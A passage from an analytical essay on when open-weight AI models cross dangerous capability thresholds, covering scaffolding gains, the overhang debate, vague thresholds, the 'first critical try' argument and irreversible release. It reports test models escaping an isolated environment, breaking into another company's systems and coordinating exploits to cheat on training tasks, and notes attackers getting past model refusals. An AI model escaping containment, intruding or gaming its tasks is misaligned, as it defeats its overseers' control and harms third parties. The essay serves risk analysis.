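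METR and Starace's study both used a baseline called ReAct, but the two versions differed. METR's version did about as well as Claude Code on technical tasks. The version in Starace's study had different tools and ran models with their reasoning turned off, and it scored lowest for four of the five models on the harder questions. Developers have also trained their models heavily for programming, so there is less for a scaffold to improve.

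A comparison of existing scaffolds also cannot show how much better a new one might be. In the notation used earlier, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds measures differences within M(t), the set of methods known at one date. Headroom depends on methods that people have yet to add to it. Two invented models show how far apart these can be:

| | Scores with known scaffolds at release | Best new scaffold, two years later | Spread at release | Later gain |
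|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20, 35, 48 | 48 | 28 | 0 |
| Model B | 47, 48, 48 | 65 | 1 | 17 |

An evaluator who picked the wrong scaffold for Model A would badly underestimate it, but trying the best scaffold would remove that risk. Careful testing of Model B would wrongly suggest that scaffolds hardly matter. Starace's results are compatible with Model A, and METR's 2026 comparison is compatible with Model B.

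None of the four studies follows one model over several years. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cannot show whether scaffolds have improved or how much room for improvement remains. If there is a lot, they expect that tracking progress in scaffolds will become important alongside tracking progress in models. If there is little, gains should continue for a short period while everyone adopts the best existing designs, then mostly stop.

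### The dispute over an AI overhang

In 2025 Gabriel Alfour argued on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that there was probably an "AI overhang", meaning that existing models could already do considerably more than anyone had got them to do. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what people later found it could do. Companies have since put far more effort into building the next model than into exploring old ones, so some of each generation's abilities remain undiscovered. Safety policies that require action when a model reaches a red line would then trigger that action too late.

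One commenter asked for a task that current models failed but could complete with a better scaffold. In their experience, models mostly failed because they weren't intelligent enough, for example, to fix a difficult bug in unfamiliar code. They added that a perfect prompt often has to contain detailed instructions for the task, so part of the intelligence comes from the person who writes it.

Alfour answered that people would know much more about using these models in three years, just as they had learned a great deal in the previous three. Someone's failure to think of an example today would therefore prove little, unless that person had worked on improving models or followed people who had tried and failed. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some further gain, since nobody can list discoveries before making them. But it doesn't show how large the gain will be, and, as Alfour accepted,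 the easiest discoveries tend to come first.

Another commenter tried to judge the room for improvement from METR's experiment with GPT-4. METR worked hard to raise the model's score but gained much less than OpenAI did through training. The commenter took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold of the next three years would not change the results drastically, and doubted that it would help more than waiting six months for a better model. Claude Opus 4 had also done fairly well on SWE-bench with only a command line, scoring 67% compared with 74%.

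Alfour replied that building coding agents is not METR's business, and that Claude Code and the programming tool Cursor exist for a reason. The comparison published the following February counts against this reply. Claude Code, which comes from a company whose business is building such agents, did no better than a simple loop when the model had to work alone. But the comparison covered only existing tools, and Alfour's main argument was about methods nobody had invented yet.

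For a released model, it also matters less whether waiting for a better model brings a larger gain than scaffolding. A company needs that comparison to decide where to spend its money, but someone assessing an open-weight model needs to know whether that model's best performance will cross a fixed threshold. A better model elsewhere doesn't lower that performance, though it can make the crossing matter less.

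One commenter held a third view, that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. The commenter argued that developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out abilities that were easy to reach, at least on the kinds of task they train for and at the budgets they use in training. The commenter could imagine very heavy spending on run-time computation bringing results forward by 6 to 12 months, but thought the cost would often make this impractical. Alfour, whose position was not so far from this, thought the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and that people consistently underestimated it.

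The commenter who doubted the value of scaffolds was more open to an overhang in training methods, because reasoning models had shown that there had been one. This matters for open-weight models because their users can apply new training methods to old weights, as Song and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These models could therefore still improve through further training even if scaffolds have little left to add.

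### Domains that developers have practised less

Developers have probably left less ability unused in programming than in most other areas, because programming earns them money and tests can check the work automatically during training. A commenter in the overhang dispute suspected that Anthropic had put at least ten times as much labour into Claude Code as anyone had put into scaffolds for agents that run a simulated business or work together through a web browser. In Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop with poor results, Anthropic said that many of the mistakes happened because the model needed better prompts and business tools. Another participant in the dispute objected that models may be worse at using a browser than at programming, so more errors there don't prove that anyone has left ability unused.

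METR noted that the abilities most relevant to severe harm might be further from what OpenAI had optimised, which could leave more easy improvements. A commenter who thought the overall room for improvement had not grown still found it plausible that a decent amount of effort could make models much more helpful for developing biological weapons, and that open-weight models are therefore more dangerous than they look.

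Hacking is probably a partial exception, because it draws on the same skills as programming and success is easy to check. Biology is harder to judge. Developers have good reasons not to train a model to plan biological attacks, so more of its ability may remain unused. But such training is difficult for companies and outsiders alike because it requires slow and expensive experiments, so even a wide gap may close slowly.

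The same commenter proposed a rough upper limit for such cases. An evaluator can assume that better elicitation would raise a model's performance on messier tasks to the level it reaches on tasks its developer trained it for. If a model completes 70% of programming tasks that take an expert four hours, but only 30% of planning tasks of that length, the evaluator would treat it as able to complete 70% of both. This assumption is cautious in most cases, but it depends on finding tasks of comparable difficulty, and a model could know more about biology than its programming results suggest. Another participant objected that such a limit cannot cover elicitation failures that nobody has thought of, and that present methods may draw out a smaller share of what more advanced models can do.

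### A rough estimate

One way to roughly compare gains on different tests is to measure what share of the distance to a perfect score each gain covers. Ursekar and colleagues used this measure for automatically designed scaffolds. The figures in the last column are calculated from scores given here and in earlier sections.

| Model and improvement | Score before and after | Share of the distance covered |
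|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, better tools and a choice among actions | 30% to 38% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, from a command line to CodeR, on software repair | 11.0% to 28.3% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, new training and scaffolds, on software repair | 9.0% to 61.4% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, checking and revising proofs, on olympiad problems | 31.6% to 85.7% | 79% |

The last three rows probably overstate what to expect from a model chosen at random, because people publish a scaffold when it works. Automatic designers that began with a good scaffold covered only about 2% of the distance on GAIA and on command-line tasks, and the commercial scaffolds in METR's comparison produced no clear gain.

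If a model already has competent training and a good scaffold, new scaffolds will plausibly cover between zero and a fifth of the remaining distance on software tasks within about a year. The olympiad result suggests that the gain can exceed a fifth even for a strong reasoning model, which Gemini 2.5 Pro already was. Fine-tuning can add much more than a fifth to an open-weight model that has had little training as an agent. There is too little evidence to give a number for dangerous work outside computer security.

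Whether closing a fifth of the gap to a perfect score matters depends on how close the model was to the threshold at release. If the threshold is a score of 60%, a model that starts at 50% has to close a fifth of its gap to reach it. A model that starts at 58% has to close only about a twentieth, and one that starts at 20% has to close half.

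## Why no moment of crossing can be identified

The invented table near the beginning could show a model crossing the threshold in month 20 because the example fixed a budget, a test and a passing score, and listed every method anyone knew. Nobody has such a list for a real model. People can also mean at least four different events when they say that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Four events with different dates

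Another invented example involves an open-weight model and a single harmful task. The threshold is success in half of all attempts, and the people a government worries about can spend $100 on each attempt.

| Months after release | What happens | The model has now crossed, if crossing means that |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Training ends. The model would succeed half the time with the right scaffold, which nobody has written. | some possible method would work |
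| 0 | The developer tests the model, sees it fail and publishes the weights. | |
| 11 | A private team writes the scaffold. An attempt costs $4,000. | someone has discovered a method that works |
| 22 | The scaffold is public, and an attempt costs $100. | the relevant people can afford it |
| 27 | One of them carries out the task. | someone has used it |

If a model crosses the threshold as soon as some possible method would elicit the dangerous ability, this model crossed during training. In that case, the developer's test missed an ability the model already had, and the model became no more dangerous after release. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls such an ability latent, because prompting or steering can bring it out, and distinguishes it from an absent ability, which the model can acquire only through training.

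This meaning is useful only if it limits which methods count. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) notes that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are Turing-complete with unbounded resources, although fixed-depth ones may not be. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given the right instructions. By that standard, many models would cross every threshold in training. A prompt could also contain the whole solution, so that the model would only have to copy it. A sensible limit would cap the computation and exclude methods that already contain the answer. Fine-tuning is a harder case. Song and colleagues taught an old model to repair software with examples from newer models, and it is debatable whether the original weights already had that skill in any useful sense.

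Even with a limit, nobody could have checked in month −3 whether a suitable method existed. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers trained on artificial tasks learned to combine simple functions after seeing relatively little variety, so the right prompt could produce an "explosion of capabilities". If a model has 20 simple skills and can apply any five in sequence, with repeats allowed, evaluators would have 20^5, or 3.2 million, sequences to test.

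Attainable capability, A(t), avoids this problem because it covers only known and affordable methods. In the example, it reaches the threshold in month 22 for a budget of $100. For a budget of $4,000, it reaches the threshold in month 11 if one team's private knowledge counts.

Attackers may not use a method until years after it becomes affordable, if at all. They may also use it before most people can afford it, since a rich attacker could have carried out the task in month 12. Which date matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should consider every method that people might plausibly find, because anyone with the weights can apply later discoveries to them. An agency planning defences needs to know when likely attackers can afford an attempt.

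### Vague thresholds

Even investigators with complete records of everything anyone did with a model might be unable to name the date it crossed a threshold, because many thresholds have no exact boundary. Anthropic, for example, describes one kind as abilities in biology "that could assist in the creation of dangerous weapons". A textbook could assist a little, and this wording doesn't specify how much assistance counts.

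Philosophers call this problem the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But after 9,999 removals, only one grain remains, and it is clearly not a heap. Some philosophers think there is an exact number of grains at which the heap ends, although nobody can know it. Others think there is no such number, only a range of borderline cases. On either view, nobody can identify the grain whose removal ended the heap.

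A model that improves in small steps raises the same problem. One more correct answer in a thousand does not make a harmless model dangerous, but enough of them might. This is no reason to doubt that some models are dangerous, just as the paradox is no reason to doubt that heaps exist. A developer can make a threshold exact by choosing a number, such as 60% on a fixed test. This gives the crossing a date, but one that means little, because a model that scores 59% is about as dangerous as one that scores 61%.

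When explaining a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

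Anthropic attributes the uncertainty mainly to the immature science of evaluation. Better tests would reduce that part of the uncertainty, but they would not establish how much assistance is too much. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which did not require knowing the date of any crossing.

### Scattered gains and private use

Other obstacles would remain even if everyone agreed on an exact threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and an open-weight model scores 48 at release. Over the next year, one person publishes a better prompt, another a search tool and a third a fine-tuned version. Each improvement adds 5 points by itself, so each person sees a model that scores 53. If the gains simply add up, all three together take the model to 63.

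The model crosses, by the definition of A(t), when the last of the three becomes public, even if nobody has yet combined them, so it can cross before anyone has seen it do the task. Adding up the published gains is unreliable because a scaffold that helps one version of a model may hurt another. Someone would have to test the combinations, and ten separate, optional improvements allow 2^10, or 1,024, of them.

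Some people will combine the improvements without telling anyone. Criminals have reasons for secrecy, and a company may keep a good scaffold to itself because it is valuable. The provider of a closed model could at least monitor the requests users send, but a person who runs downloaded weights on their own computer sends no requests to a provider. If an attack follows, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used.

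Scattered gains and private use hide the date of a crossing, so more information would help people work it out. More information can't provide an exact date when the threshold itself is vague, because the date then depends on how someone chooses to make the threshold more exact.

### A task with 20 steps

The required success rate is one such choice. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, and that the model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability p^20. In this invented example, better methods gradually raise p after release:

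| Months after release | Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Threshold newly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 4% | none |
| 6 | 90% | 12% | 10% |
| 12 | 95% | 36% | none |
| 18 | 97% | 54% | 50% |
| 30 | 99% | 82% | 80% |

The model crosses in month 6, 18 or 30, depending on whether the threshold is a success rate of 10%, 50% or 80%. Each threshold is reasonable for some attacker. An attacker who can fail safely and try again may accept 10%, while one with a single chance may want 80%.

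The dates also depend on the attacker's budget, as AISI's time horizons did. Six independent attempts with a 12% chance each give a 54% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can make six attempts therefore reaches even odds in month 6 instead of month 18, and one who can make 18 attempts has even odds on the day of release.

Between months 6 and 30, success at each step rises by 9 points, while success at the whole task rises by 70. Someone who tests only single steps could easily miss the larger rise.

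Real tasks are less regular, and some contain a step that the model cannot do at all. If the model completes 19 steps 99% of the time each and always fails the remaining one, it never completes the task. If someone then finds a way to make it complete that step 99% of the time too, its success rate on the whole task jumps from zero to 82%, and it meets all three thresholds on the same day. GLM-5.2, which stalled after step 11 of AISI's simulated attack, may be held back by a step like this. This kind of crossing happens on a specific date, but the person who found the missing method may be the only one who knows it.

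### Dating a crossing afterwards

A public demonstration gives a latest possible date for a crossing. If 25% on SWE-bench Lite had been a dangerous threshold, for example, GPT-4 Turbo had crossed it by June 2024, when it scored 28.3% with the CodeR scaffold. Someone with a better private scaffold could have reached 25% with the same model sooner.

The evidence needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. Samuel Bowman points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that one success, especially a hand-picked one, is weak evidence of a general ability, because the model may have memorised that example. If the threshold is success in half of all attempts, researchers need many attempts at different versions of the task. If a single success would be catastrophic, one successful attempt may be enough evidence.

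Failures are weaker evidence of the earliest date at which the model could have crossed the threshold. Bowman notes that a model often fails a task and then completes it when someone slightly rewords the request. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a single failure can result from chance, ambiguous wording or a program that misreads the answer. Even 20 failures in a row are not conclusive, since a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 12% chance of failing 20 independent attempts.

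How much a negative result proves depends on the quality of the test. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have crossed the threshold or not, and their test would detect 60% of crossings and never raise a false alarm. If the test detects no crossing, the probability that the model has crossed falls from 50% to about 29%. If the test would instead detect 95% of crossings, the probability falls to about 5%. In both cases, the result covers only methods that people knew at the time.

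If a thorough test in month 4 does not find the capability and a convincing demonstration in month 16 does, the crossing probably happened in the year between them, though it may have happened earlier if the first test missed it. Researchers can sometimes narrow the interval later. The weights of an open model stay the same, so they can run it with the tools and scaffolds that were public in month 10 and see whether it would have succeeded then. They cannot do this for private methods, or for a closed model that its provider has retired.

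### Harms with a definite gate

Some harmful outcomes seem to provide an exact threshold because, unlike "assistance", they either happen or don't. Examples are the compromise of a critical system and the completion of a nuclear weapon. CSIS calls the threshold for a particular actor a gate, and compares the actor's resources, including any help from AI, to a ladder that leads up to it.

An outcome can become feasible before it happens. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion. Records like these can date a break-in, but they don't show when the models first became able to carry it out. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had been coordinating exploits to cheat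 on their tasks weeks before the attack. OpenAI was running these models itself, but if an attacker used downloaded weights, investigators might have no record of the attacker's earlier attempts.

Feasibility also varies by degree and from one actor to another. In a 2026 study that CSIS describes, researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, just over 5%. Whether that counts as feasible depends on how many failures someone can tolerate. The work also required expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models and extensive laboratory screening, so it gives little indication of when a novice could do the same.

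An actor can pass through a gate even if the model doesn't change. AI may explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply the centrifuges or the fissile material. A state that has everything else it needs passes through the gate when it obtains the material. The idea of a gate is still useful because people have to specify the outcome and the actor to apply it. If they also specify a budget and a success rate, they can say much more exactly when the model crossed, though only for one of many possible actors.

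### The "first critical try"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, makes a better-known argument that also concerns a threshold people get only one chance to pass safely. The essay is about AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, rather than people who misuse a model. Scientists usually solve hard problems by trying, failing and trying again, and they can do this with weak AI systems because people survive the failures. But if a system is capable of killing everyone and its goals are wrong, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Methods tested only on weaker systems therefore have to work on the "first critical try".

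In Yudkowsky's argument, people take an irreversible step by running a system that is already dangerous. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, and it happens on an exact date. But the danger it permits may develop years later, through the work of people the developer has never met, and may have no exact date.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* offers a broader definition that fits a release better. An action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it relies on that assumption and would lead to a critical failure if the assumption were false. For example, drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison. Drinking it is still sensible, because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to claims that an AI system cannot do something.

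A developer who publishes weights because the model failed its dangerous-capability tests relies on a claim of this kind. The tests give evidence about A(0), the attainable capability at release, but the release is safe only if A(t) stays below the threshold for as long as people keep copies, allowing for any improvement in society's defences. That assumption may be as safe as the one about the water for a small, weak model, but it is much less safe for a model just below the threshold.

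Several critics of Yudkowsky reject the idea of a single decisive moment. The computer scientist Boaz Barak responded to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He argues that AI abilities have grown continuously and at different rates in different areas. He expects smaller accidents long before any AI could kill everyone, and therefore more than one chance to get things right. Clara Collier also argues in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book in Asterisk, that continuous progress would allow more than one attempt. *Continuity Assumptions* similarly argues that researchers could learn from intermediate systems, such as AIs that try to deceive people but are bad at it.

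Yudkowsky's defenders accept that people can learn from weaker systems but deny that this solves the problem. One reply to Barak is that people must still apply what they learned from survivable failures to a situation where failure kills them, however gradual the change between the two. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid. Earlier spaceflight would provide relevant experience, but people would still have only one chance to deflect it.

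The lack of an exact date does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that people would survive the failure of some systems and not of others. There can be borderline cases in between, as there are between a grain of sand and a heap. Carlsmith also allows that there may be no specific point at which an AI becomes able to take over, only a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. But without a date, a developer cannot rely on continuing as usual until the first dangerous system appears and only then taking special care. With open weights, the developer has to take that care before release, while it still has control.

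The word "first" also doesn't fit open-weight models well, because each release is separate and irrevocable. If each of 20 releases had an independent 2% chance of later crossing a threshold, the chance that at least one would cross would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Yudkowsky expects ever weaker actors to become able to build dangerous AI as computing and algorithms improve. With open weights, these actors don't have to build the model, and may only need to wait until someone publishes a better scaffold or the price of an attempt falls.

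Barak's hope of learning from smaller failures is more plausible for misuse than for an AI takeover, because most misuse would leave people able to respond. An early attack that fails or does limited damage could persuade developers to withhold the next model. But it would not help them recover the models they have already published, and a single new scaffold could make several of those more dangerous at once.

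## What can be undone after release, with closed and with open weights

If people find a dangerous new use for a model after its release, the developer's options depend mostly on who holds the weights. Every request to a closed model still goes through the provider's servers. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that this control lets the provider add filters and enforce rules on the model's use. Users of an open-weight model can copy and modify it without the developer knowing.

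| Response | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | The provider can check requests and answers | Only companies that run the model for other people can check |
| Stop one user | The provider closes the account | The user can run a private copy |
| Add a safeguard | The provider changes the service for everyone | Users can keep the old version |
| Stop new users | The provider withdraws the model | Websites can remove the files, but other copies remain |
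| Stop existing users | The provider switches the model off | Nobody can reach every copy |
| Reverse harm already done | Nobody can | Nobody can |

### The limits of control over a closed model

Withdrawing a closed model lowers its attainable capability, because a scaffold is useless without a model to run in it. But the provider has to notice the problem first. If users find a dangerous method in March and the provider learns of it in November, being able to withdraw the model protects nobody for those eight months. Monitoring can shorten the delay, though it works poorly against requests that look innocent.

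Some users also get around account bans. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). These resellers illegally sell access to a provider's API, the channel through which other programs use its model, so an attacker who loses one account can buy access to another.

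Users keep whatever the model has already produced, such as a working attack program or examples for training another model. Withdrawing the model also disrupts everyone who built a legitimate product on it, so a provider would probably tighten the safeguards first.

None of these measures affects stolen weights. A thief can run the model without the provider's filters, and the provider cannot retrieve the copy or switch it off. The danger may be smaller than after an open release as long as one group keeps the weights to itself, but it becomes the same if the thief posts them online.

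### Delisting, licences and laws for open weights

AISI notes that halting downloads of an open-weight model can slow its spread but cannot reverse the release. The developer can also publish a safer replacement so that the dangerous model falls out of use sooner. This should work for people who want a good general model, but an attacker has no reason to switch unless the replacement is better at the harmful task.

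Delisting probably works best for very large models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte per weight, a copy takes up 2.8 terabytes, and running it requires far more hardware than most people own. Many users would have to rent the model from a cloud company, and a government could order that company to stop offering it. But a state or a rich criminal group could store a copy and run it privately.

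A host that removes the original files also has to find the modified versions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, hosts thousands of variants with their safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. Laws with real penalties would deter companies, universities and hosting sites, because the authorities can identify them and they have a lot to lose. Someone who already risks prison for a cyberattack has less reason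 to worry about also being charged with possessing the model. Investigators may be able to recognise a model by a hidden mark in its weights, but AISI says people can get around such marks with some effort.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer has more control before publishing the weights. It can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it well. In a joint study, AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found this over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. AISI reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current post-training defences within minutes.

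Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as that training increased. Maier says nobody at Moonshot had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both for the open release.

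Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. These are the scores that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

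The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could probably make up much of the loss by trying more often. The test allowed three attempts per task. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would succeed in about 43% of single attempts and would solve 94% of tasks within five attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so two more attempts would help less than this.

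Fine-tuning might also restore some of the lost skill. The AISI study filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot was building on Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Moonshot's cuts may therefore be easier to reverse than the study suggests.

Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes Moonshot as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months and said it was still behind them. By this standard, a release is acceptable if a more capable model already exists, even if the released model is very good at hacking.

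### Whether newer models make old ones irrelevant

A serious objection to worrying about old models is that by the time someone finds a way to raise one past a threshold, newer models may exceed that threshold without any help. An attacker would then use a newer model, so the old release would add little danger.

The objection is easier to test with some notation. Let A(t) be the old model's attainable capability, as before, and let R(t) be the most that the same person could get from any other source for the same money, allowing for refusals and the risk of getting caught. The old model then adds

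max(0, A(t) − R(t)).

The invented model from the beginning reached a score of 63 in month 20, with a threshold of 60. How much it adds depends on the alternatives:

| Best alternative in month 20 | R(t) | What the old model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model that scores 90 but reliably refuses harmful requests, so the person relies on weaker sources | 35 | 28 points |
| The same closed model, with safeguards that a patient user can partly evade | 55 | 8 points |
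| A new open-weight model that scores 75 | 75 | Nothing |

The objection fails if the newer models are closed and their safeguards work, because a closed model that scores 90 doesn't help an attacker who can't get past its safeguards. The existence of illegal resellers suggests that many real cases lie between the first two rows.

The objection is strong if the newer models are open too, and at present it is usually strong. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On December 3, 2026, the gap was 93 days. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score on a broad index of abilities as Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in early September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.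 Three earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were between 71 and 130 days behind when their weights came out. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Suppose public closed models reach a dangerous threshold in January and open ones follow in April. If someone improves an old open model enough to cross the threshold in March, it is the only open model past the threshold for a month. If the improvement takes until June, the old model adds nothing, at least for people who can run the newer ones. Improvements to old models often come this late. Song and colleagues, for example, improved a 2024 model in 2026 with the help of newer open models that could already do the work.

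Cheaper models are improving too, so an old model doesn't necessarily have a price advantage. The security company XBOW tested a group of mid-priced models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, and found them strong at many hacking tasks. According to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), such models had struggled with moderately complex tasks six months earlier. They are now cheap enough to run many times, which sometimes lets them outperform a leading model.

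But the objection depends on developers continuing to publish stronger models. If they stopped because the models had become too dangerous, the last ones they published would remain the best open models, and every later improvement to them would raise the capability available to anyone. Mozilla reports that Washington debated and rejected a ban on open weights in 2026. In October China proposed export controls on AI-driven malware generation and on AI tools for finding software flaws. If China applied such rules to general-purpose weights, the lag would probably grow, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

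A newer model may also be worse than an older one at a dangerous task. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than its predecessor despite Moonshot's cuts, but deeper cuts in another subject could make a newer model worse at that subject. An old model trained on unfiltered biology texts could then be more dangerous than a more capable model trained without them.

The objection is also a weaker defence of open release in general. Moonshot can point out that DeepSeek's open model scores higher on the hacking test, and by the time of DeepSeek's next release, another developer may already have released a better model. Each release then adds little to the danger, but together the releases raise the level of capability that anyone can download.

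### Software flaws and biological threats

R(t) describes what attackers can get elsewhere, but the threshold moves when defenders adapt. A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of users, and AI speeds up this work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that NCSC chief Richard Horne said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in its core program in one month. If an old model becomes able to find these flaws two years later, attackers won't be able to use them against anyone who installed the updates.

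Many people don't install security updates. The NCSC found that AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 relied on known weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The same model can therefore be below the danger threshold against a well-run bank and above it against a neglected hospital network. The NCSC's Dave Chismon also warns that organisations cannot yet use AI for defence as freely as attackers use it for offence (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

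Protecting a population from a new disease requires people to develop, test, manufacture and distribute vaccines and treatments, which can't be done through a software update. Some biological defences are faster to introduce, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders and check their customers. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimates that much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. Screening would not remove most of the risk once models can help with advanced weapons research.

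When defence is slow, giving attackers access to a dangerous model even slightly earlier can do serious harm. Greenblatt guesses that releasing open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. If the risk were spread evenly over the year, releasing such a model one month earlier would mean about 8,000 more expected deaths.

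The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is very rough. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.33%, or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt says a lot depends on how many people would attempt such an attack with at least some competence, which nobody knows well.

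### The record of 2026

The NCSC said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining open models with scaffolds, in this case frameworks that security testers had built to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. The most prominent of these frameworks was Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

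Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that attackers used some older models because their safeguards were easy to overcome, and that attackers could start again after a refusal. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness in a database. CyberScoop adds that a sophisticated harness can turn an easily available open model, such as one from DeepSeek, into a powerful hacking tool.

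These reports don't quite establish the claim about old models. Nobody has published a test of the same models with the scaffolds that existed at their release, so it's unclear how much the newer frameworks added. The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers no new capability, only more speed and persistence at a lower cost. A model could still have crossed a threshold defined by the cost of an attack, but no agency or developer had set one that investigators could check.

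Kimi K3 had the largest measured gain. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reports that its weights became public in July. It scored 33.3% on Moonshot's hacking test. About three months later, Moonshot had trained a version that scored 90.5% and released one, K3.1 Pro, that scored 81%. This counts as a gain for Kimi K3 under the definition of attainable capability used here, because anyone who can afford to run K3.1 Pro now benefits from the extra training.

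Most people would call K3.1 Pro a new model, however, and few outsiders could have paid for the training. If K3.1 Pro counts as new, the case supports the objection instead, because a newer open model has made the old one irrelevant for hacking. Nobody had set a threshold on this test either, so none of these cases documents an old model crossing a predefined threshold. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because few people keep testing old models for dangerous abilities.

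In April 2026 Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe if capabilities like those of its Claude Mythos model spread to careless or hostile users. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, judged that GLM-5.3, an open model, had reached Mythos's level when it was released in August. More than a month later, he saw little public evidence of change and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked.

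A run of critical software flaws then became public in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it. One reason for calm is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from people who opened it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page. However, a month is a short time to judge the effects of a release that will remain available for years.

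### Weighing the benefits of open weights

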